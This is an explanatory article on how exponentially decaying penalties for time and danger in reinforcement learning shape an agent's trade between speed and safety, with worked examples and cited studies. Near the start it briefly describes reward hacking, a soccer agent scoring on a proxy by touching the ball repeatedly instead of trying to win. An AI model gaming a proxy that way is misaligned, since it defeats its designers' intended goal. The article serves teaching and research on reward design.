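# Penalties that decay exponentially with time and danger in reinforcement learning, and how they distort what an agent learns

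## What is a penalty that decays exponentially with time or danger?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a score for what just happened, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Designers who want the software to be both quick and careful usually include penalties for delay and danger in the score. Very often these penalties decay exponentially, which means they shrink by the same proportion with every extra step of time, or with every extra metre between the software and a hazard.

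The phrase "exponentially decaying penalty" fits at least four designs and isn't the name of a standard function. A claim that is true of one design can be false of another. All of them use an exponential and a constant that sets its steepness. That constant helps determine how much safety the agent should trade for a second of time, even if the designer didn't think of it that way.

### The vocabulary

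When a drone has to cross a yard full of trees, the agent is the program that flies it. The state is the situation at one moment, here the drone's position and speed and the positions of the trunks. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, for example "bank left if there is a trunk within two metres ahead". After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a number, perhaps 1 for reaching the far side and 0 otherwise. A penalty is a negative reward.

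An episode is one run of the task. It ends either at a time limit or in a terminal state, such as arrival or a crash, after which there are no further rewards or penalties. In *Navigation in a Three-Dimensional Urban Flow using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tonti and Vinuesa (2025) give their simulated drone at most 100 steps to get past two buildings in gusty air.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counted for less. Training increases the return, so a reward that looks sensible at a single step can still add up to something silly. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and the goal is worth 1. An agent that arrives in 15 steps collects 0.86, and one that takes 17 collects 0.84.

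Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the intended goal. Adding rewards like the one for touching the ball is called reward shaping, and one variety, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Seconds elapsed and metres of clearance are also proxies. The drone's owner wants parcels delivered without wrecks, and the exponential is a guess at how time and clearance relate to that goal.

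### Discounting

The commonest design in the family does not look like a penalty at all. Under discounting, a penalty P that lies n steps ahead counts as

P · γ^n

With γ = e^(−1/τ), the discounted penalty P · γ^n becomes P · e^(−n/τ), where τ is the time constant, the number of steps after which about 37% of the weight is left. For γ = 0.99, τ is roughly 100 steps. A crash ten steps ahead keeps 90% of its weight, a crash 100 steps ahead 37%, a crash 229 steps ahead 10%, and a crash 458 steps ahead 1%.

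Time steps mean little until they are converted into seconds, as Knox recommends in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. His example is a self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second. Values of γ that all look close to 1 discount the car's future rewards at very different rates. At γ = 0.99, a reward falls to a tenth of its value 22.9 seconds ahead. At 0.999 this takes nearly four minutes, and at 0.9 it takes 2.2 seconds. With γ = 0.9, a collision ten seconds away carries less than a thirty-thousandth of its nominal weight.

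The discount factor can also reverse which behaviour is best. Knox draws two loops that start from the same state. One pays 1 at once and then nothing on the way back, and the other pays nothing at first and then 2. The comparison is between 1 and 2γ, so the first loop wins when γ is below 0.5 and the second wins when it is above. The task and the rewards are the same in both cases. (Murphy also reads 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at the next step, a reading that matters once danger enters.)

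### A clock multiplier

A designer can instead scale a penalty by the time since the episode began:

P · e^(−t/τ)

The same idea applied to success gives a reward of R · γ^n for finishing at step n. For a single reward at the end, this equals the discounted value calculated at the start of the run. But discounting counts steps from the present, so a crash ten steps ahead has a weight of γ^10 whether the agent is in the first minute of a run or the fortieth. A clock multiplier counts from the start of the run, so a crash in the fortieth minute adds only a small penalty even when it is one step away.

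The effect on behaviour depends on which rewards the multiplier applies to. If it applies to every reward, then at time t all the agent's possible plans share the factor e^(−t/τ), which does not change their ranking. Each step further ahead multiplies rewards by another e^(−1/τ), which is equivalent to ordinary discounting with γ · e^(−1/τ) in place of γ. If the multiplier applies to only some rewards, their weight relative to the others changes during the run, and no single discount factor can reproduce that.

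OpenAI Five, by now a piece of history, had a multiplier of the partial sort. OpenAI trained this system in 2018 and 2019 to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes attack each other's base, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule. Every reward except the one for winning or losing, if it arrives at game time T, is multiplied by

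0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

This is e^(−T/τ) with a time constant of just under 20 minutes. The factor is 0.6 at ten minutes, 0.36 at twenty and about 0.1 at forty-five, which is roughly how long a game lasts. Before scaling, a hero lost 1 point for dying, so at minute 45 it lost about 0.1. The reward for a win stayed at 5 throughout, so a win offset five deaths at the start of a game and about fifty at the end.

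The multiplier was meant to offset the growth of rewards during a game, not to make the agent hurry. Heroes grow far stronger as a game goes on, so the late stages produce more total reward, both positive and negative. Berner and colleagues explain that without a correction, learning would concentrate on the end of the game and neglect the beginning. They called the multiplier a simple renormalization, which is fair, but it also made the penalty for a late death small relative to the reward for winning. They observed that human players are often cautious with a badly hurt hero, whereas the agent seemed to judge finely when attacking with one was worth the risk. It would be a stretch to attribute this to the multiplier, since winning players should care less about a late death anyway.

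### A danger penalty

Here the exponent contains distance:

−A · e^(−d/σ)

At every step, the agent receives a penalty of A·exp(−d/σ), where A is the penalty at the point of contact, d is the distance to the hazard, and σ is the distance at which the penalty falls to 37% of A. The penalty is 14% of A at 2σ, 5% at 3σ, and less than 1% at 5σ. Tonti and Vinuesa use this form for their drone, with d as the distance to the nearest obstacle. They also include a small fixed penalty at every step and a one-time failure penalty if the drone hits something. Most of the conflicts between speed and safety come from adding terms like these three together.

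Distance is a crude measure of danger, because a drone hovering beside a wall is safer than one flying at the wall from further off. Rehberg and Alexis (2026), in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, use predicted time to collision. For each direction in which their quadrotor is closing on something, they divide the distance by the closing speed. Then they take the smallest result, t, and charge

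−e^(−β·t²)

Time and danger are a single variable here, t. Squaring it keeps the penalty near full strength through the last half second and makes it almost vanish two seconds out, when the drone still has time to turn. With β set to 1 for illustration and t in seconds, the penalty is 0.78 at half a second, 0.37 at one second and 0.02 at two. A plain exponential would give 0.61, 0.37 and 0.14.

### A penalty on accumulated cost

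The last design runs the other way: the penalty grows exponentially as harm piles up. Let c be the cost at each step, for instance 1 whenever the drone is within a metre of a person. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds these costs up exactly as it adds up rewards, to an expected total C = Σ γ^t · c_t. The designer sets a budget B, and the penalty depends on the overspend. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on learning under safety constraints, writes the general form as

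ρ · φ(C − B)

where ρ is a weight and φ is any function that is zero while the agent stays within budget and never negative beyond it. Quadratic functions are the example it mentions. An exponential choice would be φ(x) = e^(x/κ) − 1 for an overspend x, with κ setting the steepness. An overspend of one κ then costs 1.7 times ρ, two cost 6.4, three cost 19 and five cost 147. "Decay" applies here only in reverse, in that the penalty collapses quickly as the overspend shrinks.

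Published reward functions for autonomous driving include a similar penalty. A flat collision penalty is the same for a bump in a car park as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a remedy in which the penalty grows exponentially with the car's speed at impact, so that fast crashes are penalised far more than slow ones. This penalty depends on the severity of one event, while the budget version depends on a running total.

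### Two ways to make an agent hurry

Discounting and a step cost both favour speed, and people often treat them as interchangeable. They are not.

With γ = 1 and a reward only at the goal, the agent has no reason to hurry. Murphy shows this with a short corridor that has a prize at one end. From the middle cell, a step towards the prize and a step away from it have the same value, because the agent can always reach the prize eventually. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route has the highest value. Another way to make the agent hurry is to keep γ at 1 and subtract 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. The return is then minus the number of steps taken, as Knox points out, so maximising the expected return means minimising the average time to the goal.

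Under discounting, an agent's incentive to finish sooner is proportional to the goal reward, so doubling the reward doubles the incentive. The incentive is weaker on longer trips because the reward is discounted more. At γ = 0.99, saving two steps adds about 0.017 of the goal reward on a 17-step trip, but about 0.006 on a 117-step trip. With a fixed penalty per step and no discounting, saving two steps adds the same amount whatever the trip length or goal reward.

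Discounting and step penalties also treat bad events differently. Discounting shrinks distant penalties as well as distant rewards, so the agent benefits from delaying a crash it cannot avoid. A step penalty leaves the penalty for the crash unchanged and adds a penalty for each step before it.

Discounting limits the total step cost. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a constant reward of 1 per step, continued forever at γ = 0.9, adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. By the same calculation, a step cost of 1 can never total more than 10, however many steps the agent takes. The first 22 steps account for about nine tenths of that limit, so all later steps together add less than 1 when discounted to the start.

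Knox would drop discounting from the definition of any episodic task, because people do not judge outcomes on an exponential scale and a discounted return is hard to interpret. An undiscounted step penalty gives a return in units of time. This advice seems sound for defining what the designer wants, but learning algorithms also use a discount factor to keep training stable. In the deep-learning papers Knox has seen, it is usually 0.99 or lower. A designer who defines an undiscounted task will therefore normally train the agent on a discounted version of it.

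### Why designers reach for exponentials

One reason to discount is that undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity in a task with no end, and there is then no way to rank two policies whose totals are both infinite. Any discount factor γ below 1 keeps the total finite as long as the individual rewards are bounded. Because the discount ratio is constant, the return now equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step, and many learning algorithms depend on this recursion. The constant ratio also keeps the ranking of two future plans from changing merely because both have come closer.

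Exponential danger penalties are attractive because they give the agent a smooth signal. In *RUMOR* (2024), a paper on robot navigation among moving obstacles, the proximity penalty is linear and stops at 0.2 metres, so a robot 0.21 metres from an obstacle gets no warning from it. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025), also on navigation, uses one divided by the distance. This penalty reaches further but grows towards infinity as the distance approaches zero, so the formula caps it at 20. The cap makes the penalty flat at distances below 0.05, where one would want it to keep rising. An exponential penalty avoids both problems because it is finite at contact and never quite reaches zero.

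An exponential penalty can become negligible even though it never quite reaches zero. The slope of the curve decays as fast as its height, so five σ away from the hazard the agent has less than 1% of the incentive to retreat that it has at contact. *Learning to Throw Objects Safely in Multi-Obstacle Environments* (2026) addresses the same problem in the reward for a robot that throws objects at a target. One exponential term, with a constant of 100, falls so steeply that a throw far from the target earns almost nothing. A second term, with a constant of 2, is meant to give poor throws some credit, so that the robot has something to improve on.

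This also weakens the third attraction, that an exponential has only one constant to tune. Rehberg and Alexis likewise reward closeness to the goal with two bell-shaped curves, a wide one to draw the drone in from far away and a narrow one for accuracy at the end. Each curve needs a width and a weight, and the designer has to balance the weights against the collision penalty and the other terms in the sum.

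## How does discounting change the trade between speed and safety?

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by two routes. The short route takes 5 steps and has a 10% chance of a crash on the last step. The long route takes 15 steps and is safe. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of P for crashing, and the episode ends either way. There is no penalty per step, so discounting is the only reason to hurry.

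With discounting, the short route is worth γ^5 · (0.9 − 0.1P) and the long route γ^15. Dividing both by γ^5 leaves a comparison between 0.9 − 0.1P and γ^10, so the safe route wins when

P > 9 − 10γ^10

| γ | Weight left after ten extra steps | Crash penalty needed for the safe route to win | Longest safe detour worth taking if P = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none | any length |
| 0.99 | 90% | none | 10 steps |
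| 0.95 | 60% | 3.0 | 2 steps |
| 0.9 | 35% | 5.5 | 1 step (a tie) |

At γ = 0.99 the agent goes the long way round even if a crash costs nothing beyond the lost goal, but only just. The switch comes at about 0.9895. On the short route the crash and the goal fall on the same step, so discounting shrinks them equally, and the whole effect comes from the ten extra steps in front of the safe prize. (When a crash comes long after the mistake that caused it, its penalty shrinks too and has to be larger still.)

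Increasing the goal reward makes a discounting agent more reckless, but has the opposite effect on an undiscounted agent with a step cost. At γ = 0.95, raising the reward from 1 to 2 doubles the penalty needed, from 3.0 to 6.0, because the incentive to hurry doubles too. With no discounting and a step cost of 0.04, the same increase in reward lowers the penalty needed from 3 to 2.

A higher γ does not always make an agent more cautious. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch pays 10 at once and the right branch pays nothing, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the 50 is discounted too heavily to beat the 10. Above it, the later loss cancels too much of the gain. Within the range, the agent takes the 50 and then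 incurs the loss one step later, so raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 makes its behaviour worse.

### Steps and seconds

Knox's car makes ten decisions a second. At γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away has about 10% of its original weight, and one 46 seconds away has about 1%. Events a minute away will probably have no noticeable effect on what the car learns.

By the same conversion, ten steps are one second. With P = 0, a car trained at γ = 0.99 will accept a one-second delay on the safer route to avoid a 10% chance of never arriving, but it won't accept 1.1 seconds. Few passengers would agree to that, yet a γ of 0.99 doesn't look like an impatient setting.

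Engineers can also change the trade between speed and safety by accident. If they double the car's rate to twenty decisions a second and leave γ at 0.99, the routes take 10 and 30 steps, and the agent now prefers the safe one only if the crash penalty is above about 0.8. Before, it preferred the safe route even without a penalty. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that the discount factor is part of the objective, not the physical sampling interval. To keep the objective the same, the engineers would have to replace γ with its square root, about 0.995.

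Step length affects the best choice in Knox's two loops in the same way. The choice flips at γ = 0.5 when the larger reward comes one step after the smaller one, but it would flip at 0.84 if the gap were four steps and at 0.983 if it were forty.

### Discounting as a chance of not surviving

Murphy's reading of 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at the next step explains where these thresholds come from. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, develop it from an argument that Peter Sozou published in 1998. A future reward is worth less, on this account, because the agent may not survive to collect it. If the hazard rate is a known constant h, the chance of surviving t steps is

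e^(−h·t) = γ^t, with γ = e^(−h)

For small hazards, h is almost equal to 1 − γ. Under any policy, an agent that discounts by γ has exactly the same expected return as an agent that does not discount but has a 1 − γ chance of dying at every step.

In the example, discounting over ten extra steps at γ = 0.99 has the same effect as a 9.6% chance of dying on the way, slightly less than the 10% risk of a crash. That chance rises to 40% at γ = 0.95 and 65% at γ = 0.9. An agent trained at 0.9 therefore acts as though the safe route were much deadlier.

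Discounting acts like a fixed chance of death at each step, and planning for such a risk is sometimes sensible. A drone whose motor can fail at any moment should prefer to land early, and Fedus and colleagues present discounting as a way to prepare a policy for risks that were absent in training. But when a simulator already contains crashes, discounting adds an imaginary risk of death to the simulated one. The imaginary death is milder than a crash, because the agent loses its future rewards but never receives the penalty P. It is also equally likely wherever the agent is and whatever it does, so the agent can't reduce the risk by being careful, only by finishing sooner.

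### When the hazard is unknown

An agent rarely knows the hazard rate. Suppose it could be anything above zero, with an exponential distribution and a mean of k. Averaging e^(−h·t) over all the possible values of h gives

1 / (1 + k·t)

This is hyperbolic discounting, which falls quickly at first and then flattens. The long tail comes from the mild worlds, where the agent would survive a long time. With k = 0.05, a reward keeps 67% of its weight after 10 steps and 17% after 100. Under an exponential discount with the same average hazard, it keeps 61% after 10 steps and 0.7% after 100.

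Psychologists and economists find that curves of this shape fit the choices of people and animals better than exponentials do. They can also reverse an agent's preference as it approaches a choice. With k = 0.05 and P = 0, an agent 100 steps before the fork plans to take the safe route, which is worth 0.148 compared with 0.144 for the riskier short route. When it reaches the fork, it takes the short route, which is now worth 0.72 compared with 0.57 for the safe one.

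*Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) objects that Sozou's argument does not justify such a reversal. An agent that has survived 100 steps has learned that the hazard is probably low, so it should have become more patient. The updating rule in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) supports this objection. Under that rule, the expected hazard falls from 0.05 to about 0.008 over those 100 steps, and the agent keeps to the safe route. The reversal appears only if the agent restarts the discount curve at every decision. To avoid restarting it, the policy has to depend on the time elapsed as well as on the state. Discounting by 1/(1 + k·t) has another drawback in tasks without an end, because a steady reward still adds up to infinity.

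Fedus and colleagues tested hyperbolic discounting on a choice among numbered paths, where a path's reward grew in proportion to its number and its length grew with the square of its number. Each episode had a hidden hazard, drawn from a distribution with k = 0.05. An agent that discounted hyperbolically with the right k estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best single γ they tried. But when k was set to half its true value, the error was 0.814, worse than with the best single γ. On a set of 19 Atari video games, hyperbolic agents did no better than exponential ones once both learned values for many discount factors at the same time, so the benefit seems to have come from learning several horizons.

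### A discount that depends on danger

Under a constant hazard, an agent loses as much by spending a minute beside a wall as by spending it beside a cliff. But the discount doesn't have to be constant. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from seven axioms of rational choice and derives a discount that can vary with the state and the action.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a method. At each step the environment reports a cost c, which is zero if the agent respects every limit. The method multiplies the reward at that step, and everything after it, by e^(−λ·c). If C is the total cost so far, a reward at step t has a weight of

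γ^t · e^(−λ·C) = e^(−t/τ − λ·C)

Time and danger now add up in a single exponent, where one unit of cost is as bad as λ·τ steps of delay. That is about 20 steps with λ = 0.2, the value used in the walking experiments, and γ = 0.99, chosen here for illustration.

If the last step of the short route has a factor of 0.9, the comparison is between 0.9 and γ^10, as it was for P = 0. So this discount accounts for the loss of the goal but not for any harm beyond it. It also gives an agent little reason to be careful when there is little future reward left to lose. If the future rewards are negative, shrinking them increases the agent's return, so danger becomes attractive. Milosevic and colleagues therefore assume rewards of zero or more, and add a constant to the rewards where a benchmark has negative ones.

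The best evidence for the approach comes from legged robots. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trained a four-legged robot under more than 60 limits, including limits on joint torque and contact force. Its factor is 1 − δ, where δ grows in proportion to the size of the worst violation. For limits that the robot must never break, such as not hitting the ground with its knees, δ can reach 1. For softer limits, the ceiling on δ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can break them early on and learn to recover. In simulation, the policies exceeded torque limits 0.5% of the time and collected a total reward of 683. A competing method for learning under constraints exceeded the limits 8% of the time and collected 593. Cutting off all future reward at any violation produced a total of zero, because the robot never learned to walk. These are averages over only four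 training runs, but the policies also worked on the physical robot, which climbed stairs and a high platform.

Milosevic and colleagues applied their exponential version to a simulated human body with 90 muscles. It learned to walk about as realistically as an established method did, with 63% of the gait cycle within the normal human range against 65%. It reached its best result after 21 million training steps, while the established method took 90 million. Results on standard safety benchmarks were mixed. In a task where a car has to press buttons, a version with fixed λ either broke the cost limit or lost most of its reward.

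The results are mixed because later violations have less weight left to remove. With λ = 0.2, a total cost of 20 leaves less than 2% of the original weight, and the next violation can remove only part of that 2%. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the survival score can stay fixed while the total cost grows without limit. The method suits limits that matter at every moment, but it is a poor way to enforce a budget on total cost.

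### One γ for the task and another for learning

So far, γ has been part of the task and has defined which route is better. Knox treats the learning algorithm's discount factor, which helps keep training stable, as a separate setting that can be lower than the task's γ.

Discounting does make learning more stable. Learning algorithms improve their value estimates by repeatedly replacing each one with the reward plus γ times the next estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that for γ below 1 this update is a contraction, so each full round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. Cutting the error to a tenth takes at most about 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 229 at γ = 0.99. This guarantee does not hold at γ = 1. Discounting also reduces noise. If every reward carried independent noise with a variance of 1, the return over an endless run would have a variance of 1/(1 − γ²), which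 is about 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99.

A low γ helps most when data are scarce. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several common algorithms, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, which is a standard way to reduce fitting to noise. Samiei and colleagues saw the benefit in a small grid world with a reward of 40 at the goal and 40 lava cells that each carried a penalty of 0.1. Agents did best with γ between 0.875 and 0.998 and worse with γ = 1, even though both scores, total reward and reward per step, were undiscounted.

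*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that lowering γ isn't feasible when the task is long and rewards are sparse, because the discounted reward for reaching the goal becomes too small to guide the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports the same tension in agents that adjust another program's settings while it runs, where a larger γ eased the planning problem but made learning less stable.

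The safety risk is that a designer mistakes the γ used in training for the γ that reflects their preferences. Suppose the designer cares about the undiscounted return and thinks a crash is as bad as an arrival is good, so P = 1. The long route is then better, with an expected return of 1 against 0.8 for the short route. But training at γ = 0.95 produces an agent that takes the short route and crashes one time in ten. The designer raises P until the crashes stop, say at 3.5. P no longer measures how bad the designer thinks a crash is, because most of it offsets the training discount. If a colleague later lowers γ to 0.9 to make learning more stable, the crashes come back.

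Researchers who work on Atari games usually train with a discount and then report undiscounted scores. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) asks that papers state the value of γ for both training and evaluation. This would not fix the mismatch, but readers could at least see it.

### Tasks that never end

A delivery drone makes many trips, so suppose the agent returns to the start immediately after each arrival or crash and sets off again, forever. Without discounting, the short route earns (0.9 − 0.1P)/5 per step and the long route earns 1/15, so the long, safe route earns more only if P is above about 5.7. Saved steps are valuable here because the agent uses them for the next delivery. Discounting raises the threshold to 5.8 at γ = 0.99 and 7.2 at γ = 0.9, a smaller effect than in the single trip. Repair time has a larger effect: if each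 crash grounds the drone for 85 steps, the two routes earn the same with P = 0, and for any longer repair the safe route earns more even without a penalty.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that discounting has no place in the definition of such continuing tasks. By the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Such a policy exists when the agent can store a separate action for every state, but a neural network of limited size may be unable to represent it. Among the policies the network can represent, one may be better in the north of the city and another in the south, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

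The obvious fix is to average the values over states, which requires choosing weights. Weighting by the starting state makes little sense if the drone never returns to it. If each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it, the discount has no effect on which policy is best. Let r be the policy's average reward per step. A drone whose state is drawn with these weights expects r at every step, so its expected discounted total is r/(1 − γ). The policy that maximises this total also maximises r, whatever γ is.

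Standard algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately instead of maximising that average, so γ still changes what they do, as it did in Knox's loops. For any finite task of this kind, there is some γ high enough that the discounted solution also has the best average reward. But the γ required depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer doesn't know in advance, and many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. Naik and colleagues prefer to maximise the average reward directly.

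Their argument is convincing about how to define a continuing task, but less so about practice. It does not apply to episodic tasks, where the sum of rewards already ranks every policy, and they concede that a discount may still be useful inside an algorithm. Average reward also ignores any single disaster the agent recovers from, because the loss per step shrinks to zero over an endless life. A discount sometimes expresses a real preference, since a hot meal is worth less if it arrives late. Average reward is also harder to work with. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains that the corresponding update is not a contraction, and that convergence results for it still come with more caveats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) finds that one common way of estimating the average reward can make learning unstable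 in deep networks.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested a compromise that keeps the discount but subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward. This improved all five algorithms they tested. Performance still fell as γ approached 1, though much less sharply than without the subtraction, so the designer still has to tune γ.

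They also compared agents trained on endless tasks with agents trained on the episodic versions. In the endless versions, a robot that fell or flipped over went back to the start and lost 10 points. Agents trained on the endless tasks did better on those tasks because they accepted more frequent resets in return for higher rewards, as the drone does when it takes the short route. Raising the reset penalty made resets rarer and sometimes also increased the total reward.

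## How large must a penalty for failure be?

A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. If it starts braking 60 metres from a wall, a crash is already certain, even though the car won't hit the wall for about 2.8 seconds. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, count an action as bad if it leaves no way to recover, even when the failure comes much later. Their example is an agent that keeps accelerating after it has passed its minimum braking distance.

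If the car makes ten decisions a second and is penalized only on impact, the penalty has to change a decision made 28 steps earlier. By then it is discounted to 75% of its full weight at γ = 0.99, but to only 5% at γ = 0.9. The car may still earn rewards for speed during those steps, and the discounted penalty has to outweigh them.

### A penalty that is always large enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) works out how large such a penalty must be. It defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. From any other state, the agent will fail within a finite time whatever it does. Whether the car can avoid failure depends on its speed as well as its position. When it is 60 metres from the wall, it cannot stop in time at 30 metres per second, but at 20 it needs only 33 metres to stop.

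The result assumes a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same effect. It also assumes that rewards are bounded, that failure ends the run, and that an agent that can no longer avoid failure will fail within some maximum time, T_f. The agent receives the penalty p once, when it fails.

Under these assumptions, there is a finite threshold for p. Above it, every policy that maximises the penalised return avoids failure wherever possible and achieves the highest return of any safe policy. Raising the penalty further does not change the best policy, since a safe agent never incurs it.

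To derive the threshold, let R ≥ 0 be the highest reward per unit of time in any doomed state, and let V be the value of the worst state in the viability kernel if the agent does as well as it safely can from there.

1. A doomed agent can get at most Rτ(1 − e^(−T_f/τ)) − p · e^(−T_f/τ), by collecting the top reward for as long as possible and then failing.
2. Entering a doomed state is never worthwhile if this is less than V.
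3. Solving for p gives p > (Rτ − V) · e^(T_f/τ) − Rτ.

The factor e^(T_f/τ) cancels the discount on a penalty that arrives T_f steps late. The table gives the threshold when R is 1 and V is 0.

| Longest time to failure | τ = 20 (γ ≈ 0.95) | τ = 100 (γ ≈ 0.99) | τ = 1,000 (γ ≈ 0.999) | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 224 | 65 | 51 | 50 |
| 200 steps | 441,000 | 639 | 221 | 200 |
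| 500 steps | 1.4 trillion | 14,700 | 649 | 500 |

Without discounting, the penalty only has to exceed what the agent can collect before it fails. Anything above that makes up for discounting. An engineer who lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.95 to steady the learning algorithm therefore multiplies the threshold for a 200-step failure by almost 700. (These figures come from the continuous-time formula. The version for discrete steps gives slightly higher ones, about 650 instead of 639 if the worst safe action pays nothing.)

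The threshold also rises when safe states carry penalties, so a designer who penalizes slowness needs a larger penalty for crashing. If the worst safe state carries a penalty of 1 per step forever, V falls to −100 at τ = 100, and the threshold for a 200-step failure rises from 639 to 1,378.

A large T_f means that the agent can postpone a failure it can't prevent. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. In the example with τ = 100, if the designer can detect within 50 steps, instead of 500, that a crash has become inevitable, and ends the run there with the penalty, the threshold drops from 14,700 to 65.

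### When a smaller penalty is enough

The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a much smaller one is often enough. The proof covers the case where an agent steps from the least valuable safe state into a doomed state and receives the maximum reward there for the longest possible time. In many tasks, no single step offers that large a gain.

Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the bound is tight. A robot drives along a shelf and receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can rest with a reward of 0. If it drives off the near edge, it receives +1 per unit of time while it falls, then hits the floor and breaks. In their plots, the shelf takes 5 time units to cross and the fall lasts 1. The bound is tight because a robot at the near edge is as far as possible from its resting place and receives the maximum reward rate throughout the fall.

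With τ = 1, this robot stays on the shelf if the penalty is above 4.4 and jumps otherwise. The threshold is 6.9 at τ = 0.5 and 4.3 at τ = 2, then climbs towards 6 as discounting disappears. A longer horizon preserves more of the penalty, but it also preserves more of the negative reward from the journey to safety, so raising γ does not always reduce the penalty needed.

The task reward can affect the required penalty even more. In another of their examples, a simulated satellite can fire a thruster towards or away from the planet, and it fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. If the satellite is rewarded only for resting at its target position, any penalty above zero is enough. But if it gets a reward of 1 whenever it is near the right height, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can collect rewards while passing through too fast to stop. A reward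 function that subtracts reward for speed and fuel use needs a penalty of 136, because it makes some safe states look worse than states where failure is unavoidable.

These penalties are so large partly because γ is only 0.6. On the satellite's longest doomed flights, discounting leaves a penalty with about half a percent of its weight. The designer can also find the satellite's doomed states by setting every task reward to zero. Any penalty then gives the doomed states a negative value and leaves all the others at exactly zero.

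The assumption that there is a longest time to failure doesn't hold in many smooth models of motion, where an agent just outside the viability kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail. One standard model of walking predicts falls that take infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are useful for control but wrong about the last moments before a fall. They compare them to a model of honeybee landing in which touchdown takes forever, though real bees extend their legs and land.

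The theory also assumes that the agent always takes its best action. Many algorithms, including soft actor-critic, give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that with this bonus, no finite penalty reproduces the safe policy exactly, because the agent gives every action some probability, even a fatal one. A larger penalty can make the probability of a fatal action as small as the designer likes. Above a finite threshold, the agent's most likely action in each state is safe.

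A bonus for random choices also has the benefit of keeping an agent away from danger. Few actions are safe near a cliff, so the agent can choose more randomly if it stays back from the edge. In a small grid world, agents with a larger bonus kept further from the cliff and took longer to reach the target. A penalty alone gives a perfect agent in a deterministic world no reason to keep this extra distance.

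### Bounds that allow for chance

The deterministic theorem does not cover the earlier two-route example, because the short route had a 10% chance of a crash. If even the safest policy sometimes fails, the agent cannot be sure of avoiding the penalty, and its size affects which policy is best. With τ = 100 and rewards of at most 1, an agent can earn no more than 100 in total, but a 1% risk of an immediate penalty of 14,700 would lower its expected return by 147. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani et al.) predicts that failure penalties will harm performance in such environments.

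Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that makes failure as unlikely as possible when it can't be ruled out. They drop discounting and assume that every run must end, either at a goal or in an unsafe state. If ordinary rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the size of their penalty is

(R_max − R_min) · D / C

and never less than the worst ordinary penalty. D is the longest expected time to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. C measures control, as the smallest difference that a choice between two policies can make to the chance of ending safely. (Taken literally, this is zero as soon as two policies are equally safe, so the definition makes sense only for policies that differ in safety.)

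In a deterministic task, C is 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and D = 200, the required penalty is 200, which matches the undiscounted column of the table above. If some choice of policy changes the chance of safety by only 10 percentage points, C is 0.1 and the required penalty is 2,000. The required penalty grows in proportion to D because, without discounting, a late penalty keeps its full size.

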